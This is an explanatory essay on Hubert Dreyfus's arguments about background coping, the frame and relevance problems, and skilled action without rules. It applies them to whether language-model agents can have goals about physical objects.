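# Dreyfus's argument from background coping and relevance, and whether AI agents can have goals about physical things

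## What Dreyfus argued against and what is asked about AI agents

Hubert Dreyfus was an American philosopher who criticised artificial intelligence (AI) for about fifty years. He argued that people find their way around the world through a bodily familiarity with it that nobody can write out as facts and rules, so computers running on facts and rules would fail at ordinary life. He drew the argument from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, philosophers in the tradition called phenomenology, which starts from how the world appears in a person's experience. AI systems now do much that his argument seemed to rule out, and their success raises the question of whether such a system can have goals about physical things at all. Dreyfus, who died in 2017, never had to face the question in this form.

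Suppose someone asks an AI agent to get a picture hung in a hallway. The agent asks for a photograph of the wall, identifies plasterboard, orders a suitable fixing and books a handyman. In a better-equipped home, it might send commands to a robot with a hammer. In either case, we can ask whether the agent's goal was about the wall, the hammer and the picture, or only about the text it was producing. The answer depends on what it takes for a goal to be about a thing. Dreyfus's writings can be used to argue that a system without a body or needs of its own has no world of things to have goals about.

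### Symbolic AI

Dreyfus's first target was symbolic AI, which stores explicit statements about the world and uses rules to draw inferences from them. Brey (2001) explains the reasoning behind this approach in *Hubert Dreyfus*. On this view, intelligence is taking in information, processing it and responding. To process information, a system needs representations, which are inner states that stand for something and can be present when that thing is absent. Symbolic AI models its representations on words such as "dog", which does not look like a dog and has no natural tie to one. The system processes each symbol by its form alone, so a program can transform the string "dog" correctly without understanding what a dog is.

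Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, stated this view most boldly in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture they published in 1976. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds expressions made of symbols and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. Their hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" here means that anything with general intelligence, including people, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that engineers can organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence, with the same scope as human action.

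They also define designation. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The friend in the hallway can therefore reply that the agent's word "picture" designates the picture, because the agent's output led to the picture being moved. A follower of Dreyfus will think this definition is far too easy to satisfy, since it doesn't mention a body or a need.

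### Dreyfus's path

In the early 1960s Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Brey reports that Dreyfus's students told him the computer had made those theories obsolete. His brother Stuart worked with computers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to assess its work on AI. He spent three months there in the summer of 1964. RAND released his findings the next year over the objections of Newell and Simon, whose research he had attacked.

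In that report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In 1957, for example, a program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work of logic. By 1962 Newell was conceding that most of the problems of organising such programs remained unsolved. Dreyfus argued that the programs ran into difficulty because they lacked abilities people rely on. A person keeps a mass of possibly relevant facts at the fringe of consciousness, tells the essential from the inessential, and leaves ambiguities open until the task requires an answer.

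*What Computers Can't Do* (1972) expanded the report into a book and gave the body a much larger part in the argument. Dreyfus objected to the plan of creating an intelligent agent by programming a digital computer. He did not claim that minds are beyond science, and he saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an intelligent agent with a body, provided its parts were sufficiently like a human being's.

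Twenty years later he reissued the book with a long new introduction as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). By then he considered symbolic AI finished, and he turned to its successor, the artificial neural network, which is a large set of simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Dreyfus welcomed networks as evidence that skilled performance does not need a theory of the domain, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do. He illustrated this with a story, possibly a legend, about an army project that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well, but someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so it had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus concluded that a network would have to share our common sense to share our sense of what counts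 as similar.

In 2007 Dreyfus published *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, a paper on researchers who had tried to build Heidegger's ideas into machines. He died in 2017, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so other people have extrapolated any views on language models attributed to him.

### From language model to agent

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a huge amount of text. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next fragment is. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Further training makes the continuations useful, so the model tends to respond to a request with an answer or a plan. Nobody writes rules about plasterboard into the model, and anything in it that functions like such rules is stored in its billions of numerical connection strengths.

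A model of this kind only produces text. It becomes a language-model agent when developers connect it to tools, memory or a robot, so that its outputs lead to actions over many steps. In the hallway case, the model might output a line, in an agreed format, that requests a search for wall fixings. Ordinary software recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model may then output an order for a fixing, or a note such as "handyman confirmed for Thursday", which the software stores and returns to the model later. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is done. If a robot is attached, the software turns outputs into movements and returns camera images or sensor readings.

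By late 2026 such agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also browse the web, send messages and buy things through accounts a user has connected. Language models can control robots too, though less reliably.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Dreyfus thought machines lacked, above all, a background, the unstated familiarity with things, practices and one's own body against which particular things show up as mattering. Someone hanging a picture steps back to see whether it is straight, puts it near eye level and keeps the nails out of a toddler's reach, usually without thinking about it. Dreyfus calls this everyday understanding "a kind of know-how", and he thought that trying to convey it to a computer as a huge system of beliefs was hopeless.

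Three different claims can grow out of this idea.

- The competence claim: a formal system cannot act skilfully in open, everyday situations.
- The mechanism claim: human skill does not work by applying rules to represented facts.
- The goal claim: a system without a bodily background cannot have goals about physical objects.

Dreyfus himself kept the competence claim and the mechanism claim apart. In 1965, after arguing that human thinking does not proceed by a computer's discrete steps, he granted that he had not yet shown that computers could not process the same information "in their own way". In the 1972 book he asked whether people actually follow formal rules when they think, and whether a digital machine could reproduce their behaviour from a formal description, however people in fact produce it. He answered no to both questions, for different reasons. Each claim also contradicts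 a different part of Newell and Simon's hypothesis. If the mechanism claim is true, people are intelligent without being physical symbol systems, so "necessary" is wrong, while "sufficient" is wrong if the competence claim is true.

The claim about goals is harder to attribute to Dreyfus. The nearest passage comes towards the end of the 1972 book, where he writes that human beings organise their world by using "their embodied capacities to satisfy their embodied needs". He sees no reason to suppose that such a world is accessible by any other means. The passage is about access to a world. It supports the claim about goals only if having a goal about a hammer requires access to the world in which something counts as a hammer, and Dreyfus does not state that premise there. The claim is therefore a reconstruction that extends what he wrote.

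Each claim can be false while another is true. Suppose an agent running on explicit rules gets pictures hung in every home in a city, on every kind of wall. The competence claim is then false, but the mechanism claim can still be true, because a carpenter may do the same job without consulting rules. Or suppose psychologists discover that carpenters do apply stored rules, too fast to notice. The mechanism claim is then false, but the goal claim, that goals need a body, can still be true, because the carpenter has a body. Finally, suppose everyone agrees that a bodiless system is trying to get the picture straight, though it fails every time. Such a system would refute the goal claim but not the competence claim.

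So a record of successful errands is direct evidence against the competence claim only. Using that record to show how human skill works, or what the agent's goals are about, requires further argument.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

The best-known story about Dreyfus is that he said computers would never play good chess and then lost to one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told it to the BBC in 2017. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, trace the story's history and find it half true. Dreyfus did lose to an MIT program called MacHack in 1967, but when he wrote in the 1965 report that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", he was describing the programs of that year. He also mentioned that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in October 1960. By 1997 a news magazine had turned that game into an assertion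 that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. The computer scientist Seymour Papert had contributed to the misreading much earlier. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, credits Dreyfus with explaining why machines can play checkers but not chess.

Dreyfus complained about this for decades. In 1997, the day after IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, Dreyfus appeared on television with Dennett. He said he had called chess a formal game from the beginning, one that computers could in principle play at championship level. The report supports the "in principle" part of this claim. In it, Dreyfus states that a digital computer can in principle always solve a problem if the data and rules are explicit, and that one could in principle calculate chess out completely. But a table in the same report lists chess and go as "uncomputable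 games".

"Uncomputable" is a misleading word here, because mathematicians use it for problems that no procedure could ever solve, and chess, being finite, is not one of them. Dreyfus meant that no computer could master chess in practice, and Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasoning. One way to play perfectly is to trace every line of play to its end, but the mathematician Claude Shannon had put the number of possible chess games at 10<sup>120</sup> or more, far too many to trace. Another way is to use a mathematical shortcut. One exists for nim, a game in which players take turns to remove any number of matches from a single row and whoever takes the last match wins. A simple calculation on the sizes of the rows, written in binary, gives a winning move whenever there is one. Nobody had such a shortcut for chess. The remaining option was to use heuristics, rules of thumb that steer the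 search towards promising moves. These have exceptions, and Dreyfus held that experts know when to break them without being able to say how they know.

The argument works only if the list of methods is complete, and it was not. Deep Blue combined search and heuristics with a store of past grandmaster games, which Dreyfus had not considered. He had also made stronger claims in print than his television reply suggests. In 1965 he argued that refining a heuristic chess program would eventually lead to circular definitions, at which point its limits would become "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". In 1972 he wrote that MacHack seemed to have stopped improving, and that the limitations of digital computers gave every reason to expect this. He never said that computers could not play good chess, but he was wrong to expect that chess programs would stop improving.

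Dreyfus's claims about everyday life are stronger than his claims about chess. In his 1972 book, he sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He placed chess among the complex formal systems, whose problems he called reproducible in principle but intractable in fact. Ordinary activities that are "regular but not rule governed", which surely include hanging a picture, form a separate area. He said that discrete techniques cannot, even in principle, directly reproduce what an adult does in these activities. By 1992 he was more guarded. He wrote that the failure of symbolic AI does not show it to be impossible, since nobody had proved that, though he saw no reason to think it could ever succeed. Summaries tend to miss this difference. In their 2024 paper *What Can Computers Do Now?*, Schuering and Schmid report him as arguing that AI would never be able to deliver common sense, which is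 fair to the 1972 book but too strong for the 1992 introduction.

How Dreyfus's argument applies to language-model agents depends on which text is used. In 1972 he asked whether a digital machine could reproduce human behaviour from any formal description. A language model is in a sense a formal description, since it consists of numbers and exact instructions for combining them, so an agent that coped with ordinary homes would count heavily against his negative answer. In 1992 his target was the narrower programme of facts and rules, and he says explicitly that computers simulating neural networks do not count as physical symbol systems. The same agent would therefore not count against his verdict on that programme, but it would count against his separate doubt, the one behind the tank story, that a network could learn to generalise as people do.

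## The frame problem and the regress of relevance

Dreyfus thought that a machine working from facts and rules could never achieve everyday competence, mainly because it could not tell which facts matter. Philosophers usually call this difficulty the "frame problem", a term computer scientists coined for a much narrower problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' versions only superficially related to the original. The two problems therefore need separate names. The frame problem is how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. The relevance problem is how to find, among everything a system knows, what bears on the present situation. Logicians have largely solved the frame problem, but Dreyfus's argument is about the relevance problem.

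### What an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the frame problem in 1969, while they were trying to describe in logic how actions change the world. In their scheme, an action changes the world from one situation to the next. In one of their examples, a person plans to get into conversation with someone by looking up their number in the telephone book and then dialing it. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to prove from written premises that the plan would work. At first they couldn't, because the premises didn't rule out the caller losing the telephone while looking up the number. They had to add a premise that the caller still has it.

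People don't need to be told that a caller still has a telephone after looking up a number. But a proof can use only what its premises imply, and "after looking up a number, the caller knows it" implies nothing about telephones. Logicians call the statements that fill such gaps frame axioms. With *n* actions and *m* changeable facts, a programmer may have to write nearly *m* × *n* of them.

A household robot might be able to perform 50 actions, such as drilling a hole or filling the kettle, and have to keep track of 200 facts that can change, such as whether the hallway picture is straight. Any action might affect any fact, so there are 50 × 200 = 10,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If a typical action changes four facts, 200 of these pairs involve a change. For each of the other 9,800, the programmer has to write a frame axiom saying that the action doesn't change the fact, such as that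 drilling a hole doesn't empty the kettle. Each additional action requires almost 200 more axioms.

People rely instead on a general assumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls this the common sense law of inertia. It is hard to express in classical logic because nobody can list all its exceptions in advance, and adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. Suppose a robot has concluded that a chair will keep its colour when moved. If it then learns that it moved the chair into a pot of paint, it will have contradictory beliefs and no way to withdraw the conclusion.

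Researchers therefore built logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion. An obvious rule for such a logic is to assume as few changes as possible, but Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 that this rule fails in a simple story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. We should conclude that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. In another version, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. Both versions contain one change after the loading, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the first.

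Raymond Reiter, who gives a full account of his solution in *Knowledge in Action* (2001), organised the statements by fact instead of by action. For each changeable fact the programmer writes one axiom, covering every way in which the fact can start or stop being true. The axiom for the picture might be:

> The picture is straight after an action if and only if either the action straightens it, or it was already straight and the action does not tilt it.

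The general form is

> F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here *F* is the fact, *s* is a situation, and *do(a, s)* is the situation that results from doing action *a* in *s*. The symbol γ⁺ stands for the conditions under which the action makes *F* true, and γ⁻ for those under which it makes *F* false. Suppose the picture is straight and the robot fills the kettle. Filling the kettle is not among the actions that tilt the picture, so it follows that the picture is still straight, without a frame axiom about kettles and pictures.

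The robot now needs 200 axioms, one for each changeable fact, instead of up to 10,000 statements. Each axiom is short because it mentions only the actions that affect its fact, so together the axioms cover only the 200 pairs of action and fact in which something changes.

In *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997), Murray Shanahan kept the default assumption and repaired the logic. The programmer lists the known effects of each action, again about 200 in this example. The logic first fixes the assumption that actions have no other effects, and only then derives what happens. This solves the problem in the story about Fred, because unloading a gun is not a listed effect of waiting. A full solution also has to deal with actions that overlap in time, actions with uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nonetheless describes the technical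 problem as more or less solved. Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) point out in *ActionReasoningBench* that the solution took decades and a great many handwritten rules.

These methods solve the problem of stating and deriving what stays the same, once someone has decided which facts and actions to include. They also depend on the programmer having listed every way a fact can change. If a slammed door can tilt the picture and the programmer forgot about doors, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion. McCarthy and Hayes had already noticed this difficulty in the telephone example. The page with the number may be missing, someone may have inked out the number, or the telephone system may be out of order, and they could add as many exceptions as they liked.

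Even the assumption that most things stay the same depends on a choice of facts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this with an invented word, "fridgeon". Every particle in the universe is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's refrigerator is switched on, so switching it on or off changes a fact about every particle. Logicians can easily write down this effect, but it is hard to say in general why the robot's list of facts should include "is straight" and leave out "is a fridgeon". In practice, the programmer leaves out "is a fridgeon" because fridgeons don't matter to anybody.

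### What remains when the logic works

A robot with 200 perfect axioms still has to decide which consequences to work out. Many symbolic programs used what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating only the parts of the record that an action directly alters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard and updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the robot didn't check for a spoon, so its record may still place the spoon in the cupboard. This may not matter if the robot is making tea, but it does if the next job is to lay the table.

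In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett (1984) describes a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the key, locates the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too, and it goes off. R1 had the bomb's location in its memory but had not worked out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. The designers then build a robot that deduces the consequences of its plans before acting. It has just finished proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. They build a third robot, with instructions to sort relevant consequences from irrelevant ones and ignore the latter. It is still outside the room, picking out thousands of consequences to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

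The last robot fails because sorting out irrelevant consequences takes time, just as considering them would. People don't seem to do this sorting. Someone pulling the wagon would worry about the bomb without ever thinking about the walls.

Fodor drew the most pessimistic conclusion from this. He believed that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations, and he compared everyday belief with scientific theory. In science, any fact may turn out to bear on any other, so a discovery in botany could in principle matter to astronomy. How well a scientist's evidence supports a hypothesis also depends on everything else the scientist believes. If ordinary thought is like this, a system may have to consider all its other beliefs to settle a single one, and it needs some way of knowing when it has considered enough. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking" and regarded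 it as a fundamental barrier to any computational account of how people form beliefs.

A faster computer doesn't obviously help, because the obstacle is working out what to look up, not the number of stored facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a search engine, which can search billions of pages in a fraction of a second and find every one that mentions both bananas and mandolins. Something first has to work out that bananas and mandolins are worth looking up.

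It is reasonable to let a machine cut its search short and sometimes get things wrong, since people miss things too. Any novice chess player fails to foresee consequences that could have been worked out. But as Fodor objected, this lower standard doesn't explain how to choose where to cut, and R1 cut its search short in the wrong place.

Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) states the frame problem most broadly. The problem is to explain, without appeal to magic, how anything fits its thoughts and actions to what is relevant when relevance changes with the context. The problem isn't limited to systems that use logic or stored sentences, so we also need to explain how people and neural networks do this. On Wheeler's reading, Dreyfus's contribution was to blame the problem partly on the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. Dreyfus thought that without that assumption,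 the problem doesn't arise for a skilled being.

### Betting on a horse

Dreyfus's own example is a bet on a horse race. A bettor normally looks at the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. Dreyfus conceded that a machine restricted to such facts might do fairly well, possibly better than the average person who studies the form. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, and there may be some growing by the track, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. Bettors don't always learn such things, but those who do can see that the facts matter.

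A programmer could store facts about veterinary medicine and about how people behave after quarrels, and label each fact with the occasions when it is useful. The philosopher Charles Taylor explained to Dreyfus why such labels won't be enough. Suppose the jockey's mother died yesterday. People often do less than their best after a death in the family, but nobody storing this fact would label it "horse racing", because it bears on an endless range of other things. A search by topic would retrieve far too much, since a search starting from "jockey", "man" and "horse" would bring back everything the machine had stored about centaurs.

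The machine could instead test every retrieved fact for its effect on the race, including the mother's death and the election of the jockey's second cousin as dogcatcher in another city. It won't finish before the race starts if it tests everything that might matter, but if it excludes some kinds of fact in advance, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race. According to Taylor, a person who wants to pick the winner already reads the newspaper looking for what could go wrong, and so notices the death notice and passes over the election.

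The example is persuasive about machines that retrieve facts and then test them one by one. It is weaker as evidence about people, because it rests on a description of how noticing feels. The reader of the death notice may also have tested the dogcatcher, quickly and unconsciously. Dreyfus needed a further argument to show that no amount of fast, unconscious testing could pick out what is relevant.

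### Micro-worlds, frames and scripts

In the late 1960s some programs seemed to handle relevance quite well. The most admired was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT. It accepted typed English commands, such as to put one block on another, and carried them out in a simulation of a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. It could also answer questions about what it had done and why.

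This setting was a micro-world, an artificial domain whose designer decides in advance which features can matter. SHRDLU's blocks had a shape, a size, a colour and a position. They couldn't be sticky or borrowed, and nobody could walk in and take one. Winograd had settled what was relevant before the program ran, so the program didn't have to determine it. Chess is similar. As Dreyfus observed, the weight of the pieces can't matter to any move in a game, though it may matter to someone manufacturing chess sets.

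Many researchers hoped to build programs that could handle everyday life by extending micro-worlds and joining them together. According to Dreyfus, the trouble started with children's stories, which programs could not follow because they lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Understanding even a story about a birthday party requires knowing what children want, what presents are for and how guests behave.

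In 1974 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, proposed a way to supply this knowledge. His "frames", which are unrelated to McCarthy and Hayes's frame problem, are data structures for familiar kinds of situations. The frame for a child's birthday party has slots for the host, the guests, the presents, the cake and the games. Each slot holds a default value until the program gets better information. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's "scripts" added an order of events. In their restaurant script, a customer enters, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Given a story in which a man orders a hamburger and later pays, a program with this script can infer that he ate it.

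Frames and scripts reduce the amount of searching a program has to do, but only if it picks the right one. With the restaurant script, for example, a program can attend to the menu and the bill and ignore the wallpaper.

### The regress

Dreyfus had published his argument against such schemes in 1972, before frames and scripts existed. He was criticising Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written conversational programs and proposed organising contexts as a tree, with the broadest at the top and narrower ones below. The argument extends easily to frames.

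A program with a frame for birthday parties and a script for restaurants might be given a scene in which a family sits at a long table with a cake, candles and presents while a man in a white shirt brings drinks. The program has to use the features of the scene to choose between the frame and the script, and the choice matters because leaving without paying is wrong in a restaurant but not at a party. Dreyfus saw two difficulties with this. First, any number of features might identify a kind of situation, including the temperature, the day of the week and the number of people present, so the program needs a way to select the relevant ones. Second, the features are ambiguous until someone interprets them. The candles may be for a birthday or just part of the restaurant's decor, and the man in the white shirt may be a waiter or an uncle.

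A broader frame for social occasions in general could lead the program to check who is paying and ignore the number of insects in the room. But the program must then recognise that this is a social occasion and not the filming of one. For that it again needs features, a way to pick them out, and a still broader frame. Dreyfus took the broadest frame to be human life as a whole. He could think of no facts by which people recognise that they are in it. They take it for granted, and a programmer who tried to write down everything they take for granted would face the same endless supply of facts, with no way to select the relevant ones.

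Minsky expected a program to guess a frame, compare it with the scene, and switch to another if the fit was poor. The program still has to judge which mismatches matter. If it guesses that the scene is a child's birthday party, a lack of balloons doesn't make the guess wrong, but something is wrong with the guess if nobody at the table knows the child whose name is on the cake.

Dreyfus also considered how people seem to avoid this regress. They rarely have to identify a situation from scratch, because they carry over expectations from a moment ago. A diner who booked a table and walked to the restaurant doesn't need to work out where he is. But Dreyfus argued that for a programmer, this only makes the regress run back in time, since something must have selected the relevant facts in the earliest situation too.

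Set out as premises, the argument is this.

1. To act sensibly in an open situation, a system must respond to the features that matter there.
2. Which features matter, and what they mean, depends on the kind of situation it is.
3. A system can settle what matters only by consulting a further representation, such as a frame, a script or a rule.
4. To consult the right representation, the system must select it from among those it has stored.
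5. To select it, the system must already have settled which features of the situation matter for that choice.
6. By premise 3, settling this means consulting another representation, which the system must select in turn, and so on without end.
7. No system can complete an endless series of consultations before it acts.

It follows that a system of the kind described in premise 3 cannot act sensibly in open situations.

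Premise 2 could be challenged by arguing that some features have the same significance everywhere. The program could then start from those features, much as a small fish called the stickleback reacts to a patch of red in the breeding season. Dreyfus replied that adult human life does not seem to contain any words or objects with such fixed significance. He regarded this as an empirical matter, and it is hard to think of a counterexample, since even a scream has a different significance when it comes from a film.

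Premise 3 is the crucial one. If it were true of people, they couldn't act sensibly, and plainly they do. So the regress gives a good reason to think people don't rely on representations at every step to settle what matters, which supports part of the mechanism claim. To get the competence claim from the same argument, Dreyfus needed premise 3 to be true of computers. He thought it was, writing that for a computer "the context itself can only be recognized according to a rule".

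### Ending the regress with a disposition

This sentence has two readings. A computer may recognise a context by looking up a rule and applying it, or it may react to the context in a regular way that an observer could describe with a rule. Only the look-up leads to a regress. Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in a story of 1895. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but insists that Achilles write down, as another premise, the rule that leads from them to the conclusion. It then asks for a rule that also covers the new premise, and Achilles fills his notebook without reaching the conclusion. The usual moral is that a reasoner must at some point draw the conclusion without adding another rule as a premise.

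In the same way, a trained disposition can end the regress. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to certain circumstances. A system with the right disposition responds to the cake, the candles and the man in the white shirt together, and behaves as people do at a party. Its training explains why it responds as it does, but it doesn't consult a record of that training, or anything else, to respond. Premise 3 is false of such a system, so there is no series of consultations to complete.

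Dreyfus came close to this reply himself in 1972. He suggested that babies are born with fixed responses to things such as nipples and smiles, and that a computer that started with a few reflexes and learned the rest might escape the difficulty. But nobody in AI was then working on this, and he couldn't see how a learner gets from fixed responses to flexible ones. Either the features it responds to keep a fixed significance, in which case it never becomes flexible, or it already interprets them in light of the situation, which is the ability that needed explaining.

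This is a false choice, because a fixed procedure can give the same feature different significance in different contexts. Suppose a machine rates the danger in a room by the formula *knife* × (*shouting* − *chopping board*), where each term is 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it isn't. A knife with shouting scores 1, a knife with a chopping board scores −1, and with no knife the score is always 0. The machine applies the same formula every time, without first classifying the situation as a kitchen or a fight, but the knife's effect on the score depends on what else is in the room. Nobody could write such a formula for all of ordinary life, but a neural network learns something like one from examples. Dreyfus acknowledged in 1992 that a trained network maps situations to responses without stored cases or rules that relate features.

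So the regress doesn't establish the competence claim for machines in general. As with chess, Dreyfus had relied on a list of possible methods that turned out to be incomplete. Papert complained early on, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that Dreyfus took his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think there was none, and here the complaint seems justified.

A symbolic program can also stop looking things up and apply a fixed procedure for choosing frames, so the regress argument doesn't even show that symbolic AI is impossible. But a programmer has to write that procedure, and it must cope with allergic horses, hired waiters and film sets. Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI is then the guarded, practical one he made in 1992, and it is a good one: nobody had managed to write such a procedure, and his description of everyday know-how gives some reason to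 expect that nobody will.

None of the seven premises mentions bodies. The regress shows that something other than a further representation must settle what matters, and a trained network without a body is one candidate. Dreyfus believed that the body and its needs settle it in people, but he has to argue for that separately. The regress doesn't directly support the claim that goals about physical objects require a body.

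The reply in terms of dispositions explains how a system could stop consulting representations, but not why it would stop in the right place. R1 stopped too early and took the bomb with it. A network might respond well to a horse's age and a jockey's record yet give no weight to a death notice, because nothing like it came up in training. Some philosophers have argued that the problem therefore arises for networks as well, and Wheeler's demand for an explanation does apply to them. Agents that keep notes face part of the old difficulty again, because a note can't help until something prompts the agent to retrieve it. People can test whether a given network responds to the odd fact that decides the case. Oka (2025) recasts the frame problem as a test of this kind for language models in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*.

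## How skilled action works without rules, and what a machine would need

If looking up further representations leads to a regress, people must settle what matters in some other way. Dreyfus thought they do it through skill. To someone who has hung a lot of pictures, a wall already looks like it will or won't hold a nail. They don't first see a neutral wall and then work out which facts about it matter for the job. Dreyfus built this account from Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, and he later used it to judge machines whose designers had also stopped relying on facts and rules.

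### Using a hammer and inspecting one

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger contrasts two ways of dealing with a thing such as a hammer. Someone hanging a picture hardly notices the hammer, because their attention is on the picture or on a conversation in the next room. Heidegger calls this the hammer's readiness-to-hand. If the head comes loose, the person stops, looks at the hammer, and sees an object with a certain weight and length and a bad joint. He calls this presence-at-hand.

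Heidegger argued that a hammer is a hammer because of nails, planks, carpentry and people's need for somewhere to live, and that a carpenter understands all this by working with the hammer. Philosophers have usually started instead from the inspected object and treated its usefulness as something people add to it. Dreyfus applied Heidegger's point to AI in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (*Artificial Intelligence*, volume 171, 2007). A programmer can add "used for hammering" to a stored description of a hammer, but this is only one more fact, and it leaves out how hammers go with nails, what people build things for, and the skill of swinging a hammer.

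*A Critical Analysis of Dreyfus's Background Knowledge* (2025) quotes a more radical passage from the same paper, about someone leaving a room. An observer can truthfully say that the person is using a door as a door, but according to Dreyfus, someone absorbed in leaving has no experience of a door, "just the immediate response to a solicitation". A solicitation is the way a situation draws a response from someone skilled, as a warm room draws one to open a window. It differs from an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what a thing allows an animal to do, because a door always affords leaving but draws a response only from someone on the way out.

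Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, collect Dreyfus's everyday examples, such as driving to the office, rolling over in bed and drumming one's fingers during a dull lecture. Dreyfus also liked to cite the basketball player Larry Bird, who said that he had often passed the ball and realised it only a moment later. These examples make it plausible that people do a great deal without deliberating, but they don't explain why people respond to the right things. Dreyfus turned to Merleau-Ponty for that explanation.

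### Learning to see what to do

In *Intelligence without representation* (2002), Dreyfus takes two ideas from Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception*. One is the intentional arc, a feedback loop between what people have done and how things look to them. Suppose someone hangs a picture from a nail in plasterboard and it falls. After a few such failures, the hollow sound of a tap on the wall draws them to reach for a different fixing. They needn't recall the pictures that fell, because their experience has changed how the wall seems to them. The results of this new response then change how the next wall will seem.

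Explaining skilled action by stored memories instead of rules raises the relevance problem again. On this account, people recall the memories that resemble the present case. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, used it to explain why someone who sees the front of a thing expects it to have a similar back. Merleau-Ponty objected that any two experiences are alike in many respects, so something has to pick out the respect that counts before the right memory can come up.

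Dreyfus thought artificial neural networks offered a solution, because a trained network responds without searching through stored cases. This shows that past experience can shape a response without being recalled, though it doesn't prove that brains work the same way.

The other idea is maximal grip, the tendency of people and higher animals to move towards a better hold on their situation. A gallery visitor steps back from a large painting until both the whole and the details are clear. The visitor didn't know the right distance beforehand and probably couldn't state it afterwards. Similarly, an expert tennis player brings the racket to a suitable angle without having that angle in mind, sensing only whether things are getting better or worse.

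Dreyfus compared this sense with a radio beacon that guides aircraft. The pilot hears a warning when the plane strays off course and nothing when it is on course, but the beacon guides the plane the whole time. A skilled person likewise feels a tension when something is off and notices nothing when all is well. So an action can have a purpose, and the person can correct it along the way, even if they have no picture of the goal in mind.

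The comparison has a weakness, since an engineer who knew where the runway was had to install the beacon. Dreyfus raised the same difficulty about the children's game in which one player searches for an object and another calls out "hot" or "cold". Only the caller needs to know where the object is. If a tennis player's feeling of tension works like these calls, something in the player seems to need to know the goal. Merleau-Ponty offered the analogy of a soap bubble, which becomes a sphere because each bit of film responds to local forces, without any plan of a sphere. A system can therefore reach an end state it doesn't represent. But soap film always pulls itself into the same kind of shape, while a tennis player has to learn a good swing, so Dreyfus still had to explain how practice could build such forces into a brain.

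### From rules to expertise

Dreyfus bases his claim that experts do not follow rules on an account of learning that he and his brother Stuart developed and presented in their book *Mind over Machine* (1986). Their account has five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise.

A novice driver follows rules that require no experience, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also uses cues that can only be learned from examples, such as the sound of a straining engine. Soon there are too many cues to attend to, so a competent driver chooses a plan that determines which ones matter. The choice is stressful because nobody can supply a rule for every situation, and the driver feels responsible for the outcome. A proficient driver approaching a wet curve simply sees that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to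 brake or ease off the accelerator. An expert does one or the other without having to decide.

The Dreyfus brothers argue that with practice, people stop relying on rules and instead learn to distinguish a large number of situations and how to respond to each. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a master chess player can tell apart about 50,000 types of position. He also observes that excellent players can choose a move in five to ten seconds without playing much worse, which leaves little time for comparing alternatives.

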